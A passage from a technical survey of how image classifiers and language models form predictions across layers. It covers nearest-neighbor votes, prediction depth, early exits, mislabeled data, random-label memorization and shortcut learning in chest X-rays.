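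Neighbor labels and decoded answers can place what sounds like the same decision at very different layers. In Llama-2-70B, neighbors agreed most on the sentiment of a sentence about 30% of the way through the layers. In Pythia-6.9B, on the same collection of film reviews, the decoded answer stayed at "positive" on average until the last layer. The models and prompts differ, so these results aren't directly comparable. Still, it is plausible that a model groups sentences by sentiment long before it ranks the word "negative" above "positive".

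Measuring both in the same model on the same inputs would show how large the gap is, but few neighbor-label studies of large language models appear to exist. Valeriani and colleagues describe their Llama-2 result as preliminary, Doimo and colleagues compared clusters with labels instead of counting neighbors, and Wolfram and Schein used no labels. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may behave differently, and outside researchers can't obtain the representations needed for a neighbor search from many of the most capable ones.

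## Single inputs that are easy, ambiguous or mispredicted

Baldock and colleagues examined image classifiers one image at a time and found at least two patterns among mispredicted images. Some have wrong-class neighbors from the start, while others have neighbors from their true class in early layers but lose them later.

### Prediction depth in 3,000 networks

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier: the convolutional networks ResNet18 and VGG16, and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. They trained 250 networks of each kind on each of four data sets, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), for a total of 3,000. In each group of 250, about 25 networks were trained without any given image.

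Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is also how most people would rank the tasks by difficulty. Within a data set, images that settled at the input were typical views of their class, while those that settled only at the softmax were mislabeled or confusing. An image with a high depth in one network also tended to have a high depth in networks trained from other random starting points. Depths in VGG16 matched those in ResNet18 more closely than those in the plain network, perhaps because VGG16 and ResNet18 are both convolutional.

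The comparison between architectures uses each image's average depth over many networks. A single network is a less reliable guide, judging by similar measures. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and scored the difficulty of every training image in several ways. Between two rankings, each based on scores averaged over five networks, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. Scores usually varied most for the hardest images. They didn't test prediction depth, but they did test a related score, how late in training the network learned an image. The depth of a hard image in one network is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

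### What a low depth predicts

For each image, Baldock and colleagues took the $R$ networks that hadn't trained on it and calculated the share that predicted the consensus class $\hat{y}^*(x)$:

$$C^*(x) = \frac{1}{R}\,\bigl|\{\, r : \hat{y}_r(x) = \hat{y}^*(x) \,\}\bigr|.$$

If 23 of 25 networks call a photograph an airplane, $C^*$ is 0.92, even if the photograph shows a bird.

In a plot of $C^*$ against average prediction depth, the images lay above a straight line that sloped downward. Nearly all the networks agreed on images with low prediction depths, but they often disagreed at high depths. This lower bound is empirical, and its slope differs between tasks. The values of $C^*$ are slightly too high because they measure agreement with a consensus class chosen by the same networks.

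When the consensus class for an image is wrong, a low depth means that nearly all the networks make the same mistake. Low-depth predictions are still more accurate on average, because the consensus is usually right. A separate test used 25 networks per data set instead of hundreds, and an image's depth in one network still predicted how closely the other 24 agreed.

Besides being learned earlier in training, images with low depths tend to have wide margins. The output margin is the gap between the network's two highest scores. The input margin is the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted class. It is hard to calculate exactly, so Baldock and colleagues estimated it as

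$$\gamma(x) \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_j) \rVert},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of the predicted class and $z_j$ the score of another. The formula divides the gap between two scores by the rate at which the gap can change as the image changes. If the gap is 6 and can shrink by 3 for each unit of change, the margin is about 2. In VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction depth and the logarithm of the margin was −0.70 for the output and −0.69 for the input. Depth therefore accounts for about half of the variation in either margin.

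These findings may largely reflect how close an image is to the boundary between two classes. An image near the boundary has a small margin, and networks with slightly different boundaries will give different predictions for it. Its neighbors are likely to include both classes until the last layers separate the classes, which gives it a high depth.

The networks were small, and Baldock and colleagues trained them without augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Their VGG16 networks classified 83% of images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, trained a VGG-16 with augmentation and reached 93.1% and 70.9%. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was therefore 7% instead of 17%, and more accurate networks may make a different mix of errors. Baldock and colleagues expected their results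 to extend to larger models and other tasks but did not test this.

In language models, the connection between depth and errors is weaker. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 data sets, using the tuned lens rather than a neighbors' vote. Right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, with 81 of 85 correlations positive, but most were weak and the largest was 0.48. A late-settling answer is therefore a poor warning of an error in these models. The link was stronger on tasks the model was better at, though this difference was statistically significant in only two of the five models.

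### One image, two depths

An image's depth can change when it is held out from training, mainly because the network may then predict a different label for it. By the end of training, the network predicts the given label for most training images, so their depth shows how early the neighbors' vote matches that label. If the network predicts another class for a held-out image, the depth shows how early the vote matches that class instead.

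If a network hasn't trained on a photograph of a bird that looks like an airplane, the photograph's neighbors may be airplanes at every layer. The network will then call it an airplane, and the photograph's depth is 0. If the network does train on the photograph, with the label "bird", the neighbors in the early layers are still airplanes, because the bird still looks like one. Training has to move the photograph among the birds somewhere before the output, and if this happens only in the last layers, its depth is close to the maximum.

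Baldock and colleagues found that the two depths were usually similar when the consensus class matched the true label. When it didn't, the depths could be far apart, as expected under this explanation.

### Four types of difficulty

Combining the two depths gives four extreme types of input. Baldock and colleagues averaged the agreement profiles of the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to each extreme, using ResNet18 networks that hadn't been trained on those images. They also picked out the most extreme images of birds.

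| Type | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Neighbors when held out | Birds of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | low | low | true class at every layer | small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | low | high | wrong class at every layer | birds flying against a blue background |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | high | low | true class in early layers, wrong class later | ostriches |
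| Ambiguous | high | high | little support for the true or the consensus class early, moderate support for the consensus class later | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

For easy images, like the earlier cat A, the share of neighbors from the true class rises steadily through the network. For images that look like a different class, like cat D, the share from the wrong class rises in much the same way.

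The ostriches' neighbors follow a pattern similar to cat C's. In the early layers a moderate majority are birds, and in later layers another class becomes the most common. Such images may resemble both their own class and another one. A network that trains on an ostrich with its label easily groups it with other birds, but without the label the later layers tend to group it with another class.

In the early layers, ambiguous images have few neighbors from either the true class or the consensus class. The network's answer often depends on the random starting point and on which other images it trained on. The consensus is still right for a sizeable fraction of these images, so a high depth alone doesn't mean that the prediction is wrong.

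The hypothesis that a change in neighbor labels marks a misprediction therefore holds for the ostriches but not for the birds in flight, whose neighbors are mostly labeled "airplane" from the beginning. A monitor that checked only for changing labels or only for low agreement would miss these errors.

These profiles describe the extremes, and most images lie somewhere between the four types.

### From 25% to 98% with a layer-4 probe

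If ostriches are among birds in the early layers, a vote among their nearest neighbors in an early or middle layer should classify them better than the whole network does. Baldock and colleagues tested this on the 100 images closest to the "ambiguous unless the label is given" extreme. The full ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly, while a vote among the 30 nearest neighbors at layer 4 classified 98% correctly.

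The way the images were chosen almost guarantees a large improvement. An image has a low depth in training if, when the network trains on it with its true label, its neighbors already vote for that label in an early layer. One image out of 45,000 has little influence on the early layers, so its early neighbors are probably much the same when it is held out. An image has a high depth when held out if the vote in some late layer still differs from the final prediction. For an image whose early neighbors are right, the most likely reason is that the final prediction is wrong. Choosing images by these two depths is therefore close to choosing the ones that an early vote gets right and the network gets wrong.

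Nobody can choose new images this way, because finding an image's depth when it is in the training set requires training networks on it with its true label. Finding its depth when it is held out doesn't require the label, but that depth is also high for images that are ambiguous at every layer.

Using the layer-4 vote whenever it disagrees with the network is the same as using it for every image, so it improves accuracy only if the vote is more accurate than the network overall. A middle layer's vote is usually less accurate, so the replacement would usually cause more errors than it fixed. A useful rule needs some further sign of which disputed predictions to replace, and Baldock and colleagues didn't propose one.

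Even a perfect rule for these 100 images would add only 73 correct answers, raising overall accuracy on the experiment's 50,000 images by about 0.15 percentage points. The result is better evidence that such images exist than that early layers can improve accuracy in practice.

### Right at an early exit, wrong at the end

Kaya and colleagues found the same pattern without using neighbors. They attached six small classifiers to a trained network, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each one is an early exit, where the network could give an answer without running its remaining layers. They trained only the added classifiers, so the network's own weights and final predictions stayed the same.

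In one test, a VGG-16 correctly classified 59% of the images in Tiny ImageNet, a data set of small photographs in 200 classes. At least one of the network's seven answers, six from early exits and one final, was right for 75% of the images. For the 16% in between, an early answer was right but the final one was wrong, and these images made up about 39% of the network's errors. Across the networks and data sets tested, this share was as high as 50%.

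Kaya and colleagues call this "overthinking", and they found 46 images that only the first exit classified correctly. One showed a banana, which the final classifier labeled as ice cream. A map of the influential parts of the image suggested that the first exit relied on the banana's overall shape, while the final classifier relied on details such as its exposed top. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that can mislead, but 46 images chosen for this behavior can't show how often it happens.

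The researchers added the early classifiers as readouts, and the original network never used their answers. A correct early answer followed by a wrong final one therefore doesn't show that the network reached the right decision and then reversed it. The count also includes lucky guesses, because seven attempts are more likely to include a right answer than one attempt is.

When there are few classes, an earlier layer can easily be right by chance. In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of the 12 layers of a DINOv2 transformer, for each of 16 data sets. At least one earlier layer's classifier was right on 18% to 76% of the images that the last layer's classifier got wrong, depending on the data set. The figure was 69% on the only data set with two classes. Random guesses, one for each of the 11 earlier layers, would have included the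 right answer for more than 99.9% of those images, so 69% is no evidence of useful information in the earlier layers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figure was 18%, and random guessing can't explain much of that. But if the right class is a close second at the last layer, a slightly different classifier could easily put it first.

Early answers can also appear and disappear several times. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied MSDNet, whose exits are built in and trained with the rest of the network. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose at every exit, yet about 30% of test images were classified correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one. For about 25%, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 at some point. One image's true class had a probability of about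 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last, so the right answer for that image was not lost at any single layer.

### Choosing an early answer without the label

Kaya and colleagues tried to use correct early answers by stopping the VGG-16 described above at the first exit that was confident enough. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, less than 2 of the 16 percentage points that a perfect choice among the exits would have gained. The correct early answers that the network later replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, so a confidence threshold misses most of them.

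Predictions at an early exit can also be wrong despite high confidence. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025), a study of rules for stopping early, reports that at layer 4 of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, the wrong class had a probability above 0.7 for about 12% of inputs in a two-class task.

Disagreement between exits is more useful as a warning than as a correction. Kaya and colleagues added up how far each early exit's probabilities $F_i(x)$ were from the final ones:

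$$\text{confusion}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lVert F_{\text{final}}(x) - F_i(x) \rVert_1.$$

After rescaling, confusion averaged −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the network's 4,135 errors, 980 had higher final confidence than the average correct prediction, but only 228 had lower confusion. In those 228, as with the birds in flight, the exits agree on the wrong answer about as well as they normally agree on a right one. For the remaining errors, high confusion suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which exit to trust.

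Later methods have gained a little accuracy this way. An early-exit rule in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) reached 71.81% accuracy with about half of an MSDNet's layers, compared with 71.64% for the reference it was meant to match. Jazbec and colleagues combined the answers of successive exits so that a class that had lost support would seldom return. This reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images with a forgotten correct answer from about 30% to 13%, but had only a modest effect on accuracy.

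*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a residual network has a threshold at which every training example that exits early gets the correct class. These are not the inputs of interest here, because training has already used their labels.

Combining layers works better than choosing between them. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network to merge the representations from several layers into one and classify the result without needing the label. Averaged over the 16 data sets, it closed 45% of the gap between the best single layer and a perfect choice among layers. So earlier layers contain usable information that a classifier on one layer misses. However, the method learns new features from the layers together, so some of its gain may be on images that no single layer classified correctly.

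Stopping early is easier to justify when the later layers go wrong for a known reason, because one stopping layer can then work for a whole group of inputs. Ordinary mistakes have no such common cause, so each would need its own stopping point. When Halawi and colleagues used prompts with wrongly labeled examples, an answer decoded at layer 19 of Llama-2-7B was more accurate than the final one on all 14 data sets. Prompts with random labels, or with half of the labels wrong, had a similar effect. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early beat the full model on most data sets when the prompt was harmful, and that some thresholds achieved this without much loss when the prompt was helpful.

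### Wrong labels and rare subgroups

Sometimes the network is right and the label is wrong. The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors procedure can find such cases by turning nonconformity into a score called credibility. Let $A$ be the nonconformity scores of a set of held-out examples, each calculated for the example's own label. The credibility of a prediction is

$$\max_c \frac{|\{\, \alpha' \in A : \alpha' \ge \alpha(x,c) \,\}|}{|A|}.$$

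The network called cat D a dog. Out of a possible 40, cat D's nonconformity score was 2 for "dog" and 38 for "cat". If 600 of 750 held-out examples scored 2 or more, the credibility of "dog" would be 0.8. Hardly any held-out example would score as high as 38.

In the MNIST and SVHN test sets, some images had high credibility but a prediction that contradicted the label. Some of these were clearly mislabeled, including a handwritten 4 labeled 9 and a house-number 5 labeled 1. Other labels were debatable. For example, one handwritten digit looks like a 5 corrected to a 0. A search for such images among traffic signs found none that were mislabeled. The published images are a selection, so they don't establish how often an image found this way is mislabeled.

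The same search would also find a correctly labeled bird that looks like an airplane, because its neighbors mostly share a class that differs from its label, as a mislabeled digit's neighbors do. Baldock and colleagues found that networks process the two kinds of image in similar ways, and they warn that this is a problem for fairness when people use such readings to clean a data set. Removing every image whose neighbors' class differs from its label would also remove correctly labeled images that look unusual.

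Neighbor labels alone also can't distinguish examples of rare subgroups from poor-quality images. A photograph of a rare kind of bird resembles few training images, so its neighbors come from various classes and its depth is high whether or not the network trains on it. The same is true of a blurred or damaged photograph. The blurred photograph may be worthless for training, but the photograph of the rare bird may be one of the few examples from which the network could learn to recognize that kind.

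The images flagged as difficult can also change from one set of networks to another. Kwok and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half, using scores averaged over five networks. When they repeated the process with five other networks, between 5% and 20% of the images changed halves. They conclude that identifying individual mislabeled images from a few training runs is error-prone.

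### Adding human judgments

Human labels can supply some of the missing information. DifficultyEyes, an interactive tool built by Meng and colleagues, compares three measures of difficulty for each image: the share of its neighbors in pixel space that have a different label, its prediction depth, and the number of people whose label differs from the official one. The third measure uses labels from about 51 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If an image is officially labeled a bird and nearly everyone agrees, the label is probably right, even if all the image's neighbors are airplanes.

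The tool displays how the neighbors' vote changes from layer to layer for groups of images, and users can open the neighboring training images at each layer. Meng and colleagues tried it on a VGG16 with an accuracy of 89.93%. They first selected images that were easy by all three measures but the network misclassified. One was an airplane seen directly from the side, which the network classified as a ship. Most of the airplanes among its neighbors at the input and in early layers were seen at an angle, with their wings visible. The network also classified a truck without a cabin as a ship, although the image's very low prediction depth would have suggested a safe prediction. It misclassified ships with a red stripe or a green deck too, perhaps because red is common among trucks and green among frogs.

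Another group of images was easy for people to classify and had pixel neighbors of the right class, but settled only in late layers. For some airplane pictures, the neighboring images suggested that the network had treated the plane's white trail as a bird's neck or leg, or as a branch with a bird on it.

A third group had neighbors whose labels differed from the network's final prediction at layer after layer. Many of these images were cats, and their neighbors in the inner layers consistently voted for "cat". They are a second example, in a network that another team trained, of images that start among neighbors of their true class and are later misclassified. Meng and colleagues suggest that the images lie close to the network's decision boundary or that the network hasn't learned enough about them.

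All these explanations are guesses based on the neighbors, and Meng and colleagues present them as starting points for further tests. For example, one could test the explanation for the red stripe by recoloring the stripe and seeing whether the network's prediction changes. Meng and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the tool with users.

### A football among basketball players

Even when all the neighbors have the predicted label, that label doesn't show which feature they share with the input. Stock and Cissé found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet classifies a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". A later test used Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to find the ten training images in the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph at the last hidden layer.

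All ten images showed basketball players, seven of them Black and three white. Because the search covered only the predicted class, their labels had to agree, and only their content was informative. Like the photograph of Obama, they showed a ball of a similar color in the air, often near the top of the picture. Many of the players also wore white and held their arms in a similar position to his. Any of these features, or skin color, could have made the images close to the photograph.

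Cropping the football out of the photograph changed the prediction to "racket". The nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, with one hand in the air and a green background. The change suggests that the ball contributed to the first prediction, but it doesn't rule out a role for skin color. Cropping also changed the framing and removed part of the background, so even the ball's effect is uncertain. Separating the possible causes would require pictures that differ in one feature at a time, such as the same photograph with only the ball painted out.

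## Training experiments with planted labels and shortcuts

Nobody could tell which feature had placed Obama's photograph among the basketball players, because the training data had not been controlled. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cause in the training data, for example by giving some images a random label or adding a white patch to every image of one class. Because they know which images they changed and how, they can predict how the neighbors should change. They can also train a second network on the unaltered data for comparison, and test the network trained on the altered data on images without the planted feature to see whether its answers depend on that feature.

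These experiments change the training data or the training method but don't edit the layers of the finished network. They can therefore show what changes an input's neighbors, but not whether the layer where the neighbors change is the one that determines the network's answer.

### Random labels for 40% of the images

Baldock and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept those labels fixed while training VGG16. Each mislabeled image then has an original label, which describes the picture, and an assigned label, which the network has to learn. If a cat picture is assigned the label "truck", the network can learn that label only by memorizing it, because nothing in the picture suggests a truck.

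In the early layers, the neighbors' vote gave mislabeled images their original labels. In later layers, the votes shifted toward the assigned labels. The network's own predictions for these images went through the same stages during training, first matching the original labels and only later the assigned ones.

It may seem odd that the early vote favors the original class when so many of the neighbors have random labels too. But random labels are spread thinly over the classes. Take a group of neighbors that all originally belonged to one class, and suppose that a share $\gamma$ of the labels has been redrawn evenly from $L$ classes. The expected shares are

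$$\text{original label: } 1-\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{L}, \qquad \text{each other label: } \frac{\gamma}{L}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $L = 10$, these are 64% and 4%. Among 30 neighbors that were all originally cats, about 19 would vote for "cat" and one for "truck". "Truck" can win only if a later layer moves the picture away from the cats, so the late change shows that the representation really moved.

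Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, used the same reasoning to explain why networks tolerate many wrong labels. In their experiments with 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, a network still classified almost all test images correctly when the errors were scattered at random, but accuracy dropped to about 80% when they were concentrated in groups of similar images.

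Real labeling mistakes may well be concentrated in certain kinds of examples. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle a cat. A poodle's nearest neighbors are then likely to be other poodles with the same wrong label, so the vote may already be "cat" in the early layers and not change later. Even scattered mistakes are more likely to change the vote when each class is usually mislabeled as one particular other class. If 40% of cats are labeled "dog", a vote among 30 neighboring cats still gives "cat" a majority on average, but "dog" wins by chance about one time in ten. The pattern that Baldock and colleagues found is therefore a good test of how networks memorize random labels, but a poor guide to labeling errors in general.

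### When every label is random

A network can still learn what cats look like when 60% of the labels are intact. Cohen and colleagues removed that possibility by assigning random labels to all the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their Wide-ResNet learned the assigned labels almost perfectly, misclassifying 14 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. It did no better than guessing on test images.

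The neighbors at the last hidden layer still matched the network's predictions on those test images. The match was nearly perfect for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 85% for CIFAR-100. Strong agreement with the predicted label near the output therefore shows that the network's final step gives nearby representations the same answer, whether or not the answer makes sense. It is not evidence that the network has learned anything that applies to new images.

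Neighbors can also agree on a label the network was never trained on. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels, along with a projector, a small network that turned the ResNet's output into class scores. At several layers, they then classified each test image by a vote among the true labels of its 20 neighbors and checked the results.

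Without augmentation, the neighbors' vote matched the true class less often at deeper layers. At the first point measured, it was right for 34.3% of images, almost as many as in an untrained network (36.9%). At the end of the ResNet, it was right for only 12.4%, compared with 40.2% before training. At the output, it was right for 10.5%, which is about chance.

Augmentation, which meant training on randomly cropped, recolored, flipped and blended versions of the images, reversed this. The vote at the end of the ResNet was right for 76.2% of test images, although the network still fitted the random labels of the original training images perfectly. A second vote using the random labels stayed at chance throughout the ResNet and became accurate only in the projector, where the true classes disappeared.

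Anagnostidis and colleagues' explanation is that augmentation produces more pictures than the network can memorize one by one, so the network has to treat the altered versions of a picture as the same picture. The features that make this possible also bring different pictures of the same class together. In one test of this idea, they replaced the altered versions with other images of the same true class, 50 for each of 1,000 training images. The vote fell to 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of 1,000 images. It should have risen if a shared class were enough, so it matters that the versions resemble each other.

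The earlier layers of this ResNet grouped the images by kind, and the last few layers then gave them unrelated labels. The network had never learned the true labels, so a profile showing the true classes coming together through the layers might mislead someone into concluding that its output was forming as "cat" or "ship".

Random labels also delay the separation of the assigned classes when researchers measure it by class averages instead of neighbors' votes. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the first layer where every class could be told apart by its average representation. The more labels they randomized, the later this layer came. This fits the neighbor results, since images that share a random label have no common feature for the early layers to group them by.

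### Shrinking the margins

Baldock and colleagues also tested the connection between low prediction depths and wide output margins (the gaps between the two highest scores) by training networks in a way that does not encourage wide margins.

Their control used cross-entropy, the standard loss function for classifiers, which keeps rewarding a larger margin even after the prediction is right. The alternative was a zero-margin hinge loss. For an image with label $i$ and class scores $z$, it amounts to

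$$\sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i),$$

which is zero as soon as the right class has the highest score, by any amount. They also replaced the usual training steps, each based on a small batch of images, with very small steps based on all the images at once. Earlier research had linked small batches and large steps to wider margins.

Calculating each step from all the images is expensive, so they used only two CIFAR-10 classes, horse and deer, with 4,096 training images in total. They trained VGG16 with each combination of loss and step:

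| Loss | Training steps | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | small batches, larger steps | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy | all images, tiny steps | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge | small batches, larger steps | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge | all images, tiny steps | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Together the two changes reduced the margin by about five orders of magnitude. They also delayed the clustering of the classes, so that the training images formed accurate clusters only in the last layers. Through most of the network, the neighbors' vote was only slightly more accurate than in an untrained network. None of the other three combinations had this effect.

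The result matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that small margins cause late clustering. The hinge loss with ordinary steps cut the margin by a factor of more than 250 without pushing the clustering to the last layers. The network with the smallest margins was also much less accurate, on a task where guessing would be right half the time, so it may simply have learned little in its early layers.

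There is also reason to doubt that the size of the margin matters in itself. Dividing the last layer's weights and offsets by 80,000 in a finished network would shrink every output margin by that factor without changing any prediction, any hidden representation or its neighbors. More likely, the way a network is trained affects both its margins and the layers where its classes cluster. Baldock and colleagues were also cautious, writing that many unknowns may contribute to the effect and that "we simply report the intervention and the outcome."

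### Two pictures, one label

A network can only memorize a random label, whereas a shortcut lets it predict labels without the real feature, at least during training. Murali and colleagues proposed that a shortcut harms a network only if it is easier to learn than the real feature, and they used prediction depth to measure how easy each is to learn.

To test this, they stacked two small pictures into one image. The upper picture, perhaps a digit 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the lower one, perhaps a coat or a dress, was the real feature. During training the two always went together, so a network could get every answer right using either one. The researchers then blacked out the upper picture and measured how often the network still classified the image correctly. They call this core-only accuracy, and with two classes, guessing gives 50%.

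The table shows the results for ResNet18, averaged over four runs. The numbers in brackets are the mean prediction depths of the data sets. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Shortcut (upper picture) | Real feature (lower picture) | Easier of the two | Accuracy with both pictures | Core-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | real feature | 99.1% | 99.0% |
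| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | shortcut | 99.95% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | real feature | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | shortcut | 99.97% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | real feature | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | shortcut | 99.97% | 68.8% |

Core-only accuracy stayed above 98% when the shortcut was harder than the real feature, but fell to about 50% in two of the three pairs when the shortcut was easier. Accuracy with both pictures present was close to 100% in every case, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

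The exception is the last pair, where core-only accuracy averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. Murali and colleagues observed that networks with different random starting points relied on different features. They attribute this to the small difference in depth, only 1.1 layers. But MNIST and Fashion MNIST differ by only 1.7 layers, and networks trained on that pair consistently relied on the shortcut. Six pairs are too few to show how large the difference has to be for that to happen.

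The size of the patch may also have mattered. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which the paper calls availability. The researchers trained ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the class. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even if the square predicted the class more reliably. The white patch was easy to recognize but measured only 5 by 5 pixels, about 1% of the stacked image.

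A large object also affects more pixels, so it contributes more to the distance between two images. Prediction depth may partly reflect this effect as well as how much processing a feature needs. In simpler networks, Hermann and colleagues found that the preference for the more available feature grew with the number of layers and was much weaker without nonlinear steps.

Whether a shortcut is easy also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting images of digits into even and odd, where images in one class have a white patch in the lower left corner and images in the other have it in the lower right. A fully connected network can learn to use the patch's position, but the patch does no harm to a network that processes pieces of the image separately and then combines them without regard to position, because that network can't use the difference between the corners.

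### A white patch and a green field

For the stacked images, the depths are those of each of the two data sets separately. Murali and colleagues also measured how a shortcut changes the depth of the images that contain it. They added a white patch to every KMNIST image, in a different place for each of the ten classes, and trained one VGG16 on the altered images and another on the originals.

The mean prediction depth was 1.06 with the patch and 5.25 without it. The network trained with the patch classified only about 8% of the original characters correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while the other network reached about 98%. This is their strongest result, because the patch is a known cause of the early agreement and a separate test confirms that the network's answers depended on it.

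To see what brought the neighbors together, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a result. It normally explains a network's output. To apply it to a hidden layer, they used a smooth version of the neighbors' vote,

$$g_\ell(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N_\ell(x),\; y_i = 1} e^{-d_i/s}}{\sum_{i \in N_\ell(x)} e^{-d_i/s}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to neighbor $i$, $s$ is the median of these distances, and $y_i = 1$ marks the class of interest. Closer neighbors count for more, and a small change in the image changes the vote slightly instead of not at all. At layer 1, the highlighted area was mainly the patch.

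Such a map shows which part of the picture affects the neighbors' vote at that layer, which is not necessarily the part that affects the network's answer. The drop to 8% is the evidence that the network relied on the patch.

A second experiment used photographs in which 90% of the training cows stood on grass and 90% of the training birds were on water. A ResNet-18 classified 97.2% of the training images correctly, and many of them had a prediction depth of 1. On test images with cows on water and birds on grass, accuracy was 59.9%. The researchers then trained the network on equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. The depths shifted toward later layers, and accuracy on the unusual combinations rose to 80.2%.

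In this comparison, the task stays the same and only the link between animal and background disappears, so the lower depths in the first network can't have come from cows and birds being easy to tell apart. For dogs and lizards, Murali and colleagues again found an early peak, and accuracy fell from 87.2% in training to 63.9% when the backgrounds were reversed.

### Chest X-rays

Medical data sets contain shortcuts that nobody planted. Murali and colleagues began with two data sets whose shortcuts came from combining images from different sources. In one, the X-rays of Covid-19 patients came from online repositories and those of other patients from a hospital collection. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one source and 90% of the healthy images from another. A network can do well on such data by recognizing an image's source.

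They trained DenseNet121, a common network for medical images, on each collection. In both cases most prediction depths lay between layers 1 and 4. At layer 4, the parts of the image that most affected the neighbors' vote were outside the lungs, although both diseases mainly affect the lungs.

The third case involved a real shortcut within one collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead. Such a network would be least useful for patients who have not yet been treated.

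The depths in this network were less concentrated in the first layers, but had clear peaks at layers 4 and 40. The heat maps for the initial layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. To measure how much the drains mattered, the researchers compared two groups of diseased patients, those with a drain and those without, against the same healthy patients. The AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.74 without. AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5.

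They also built two data sets with the same healthy patients, one in which every diseased patient had a drain and one in which none did. The mean prediction depth was 53.43 with drains and 75.33 without.

These results are less conclusive than those for the white patch, because the comparison is between different patients. Patients with a drain may have had a more severe or more visible collapse, which would also raise the AUC. The NIH collection also doesn't record who had a drain, so the researchers trained another network to recognize drains, using radiology reports from a different collection. Its mistakes will have put some patients in the wrong group. Editing the drain out of the same X-rays would be a cleaner test. Still, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar dependence in networks trained on CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. The networks' performance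 dropped when images with drains were left out.

### An early peak as a warning

If easy shortcuts settle in the first layers, they might be detectable before training is over. Murali and colleagues suggest the following check:

1. After one or two passes through the training data, calculate the prediction depths. Leave the depth undefined for images whose neighbors are still too evenly divided.
2. Plot how many images settle at each layer and look for a peak near the input.
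3. Ask whether the task is one that a few layers should be able to solve.
4. If not, use heat maps at the layer of the peak to look for a feature that shouldn't matter.

In the NIH network, the peaks at layers 4 and 40 were visible after the first pass and hardly changed afterward. A third peak, at layer 88, grew as images with undefined depths settled there. In the other data sets with shortcuts, the early peaks were visible by the second pass. Accuracy and AUC, which people usually monitor during training, showed no such sign of the shortcuts.

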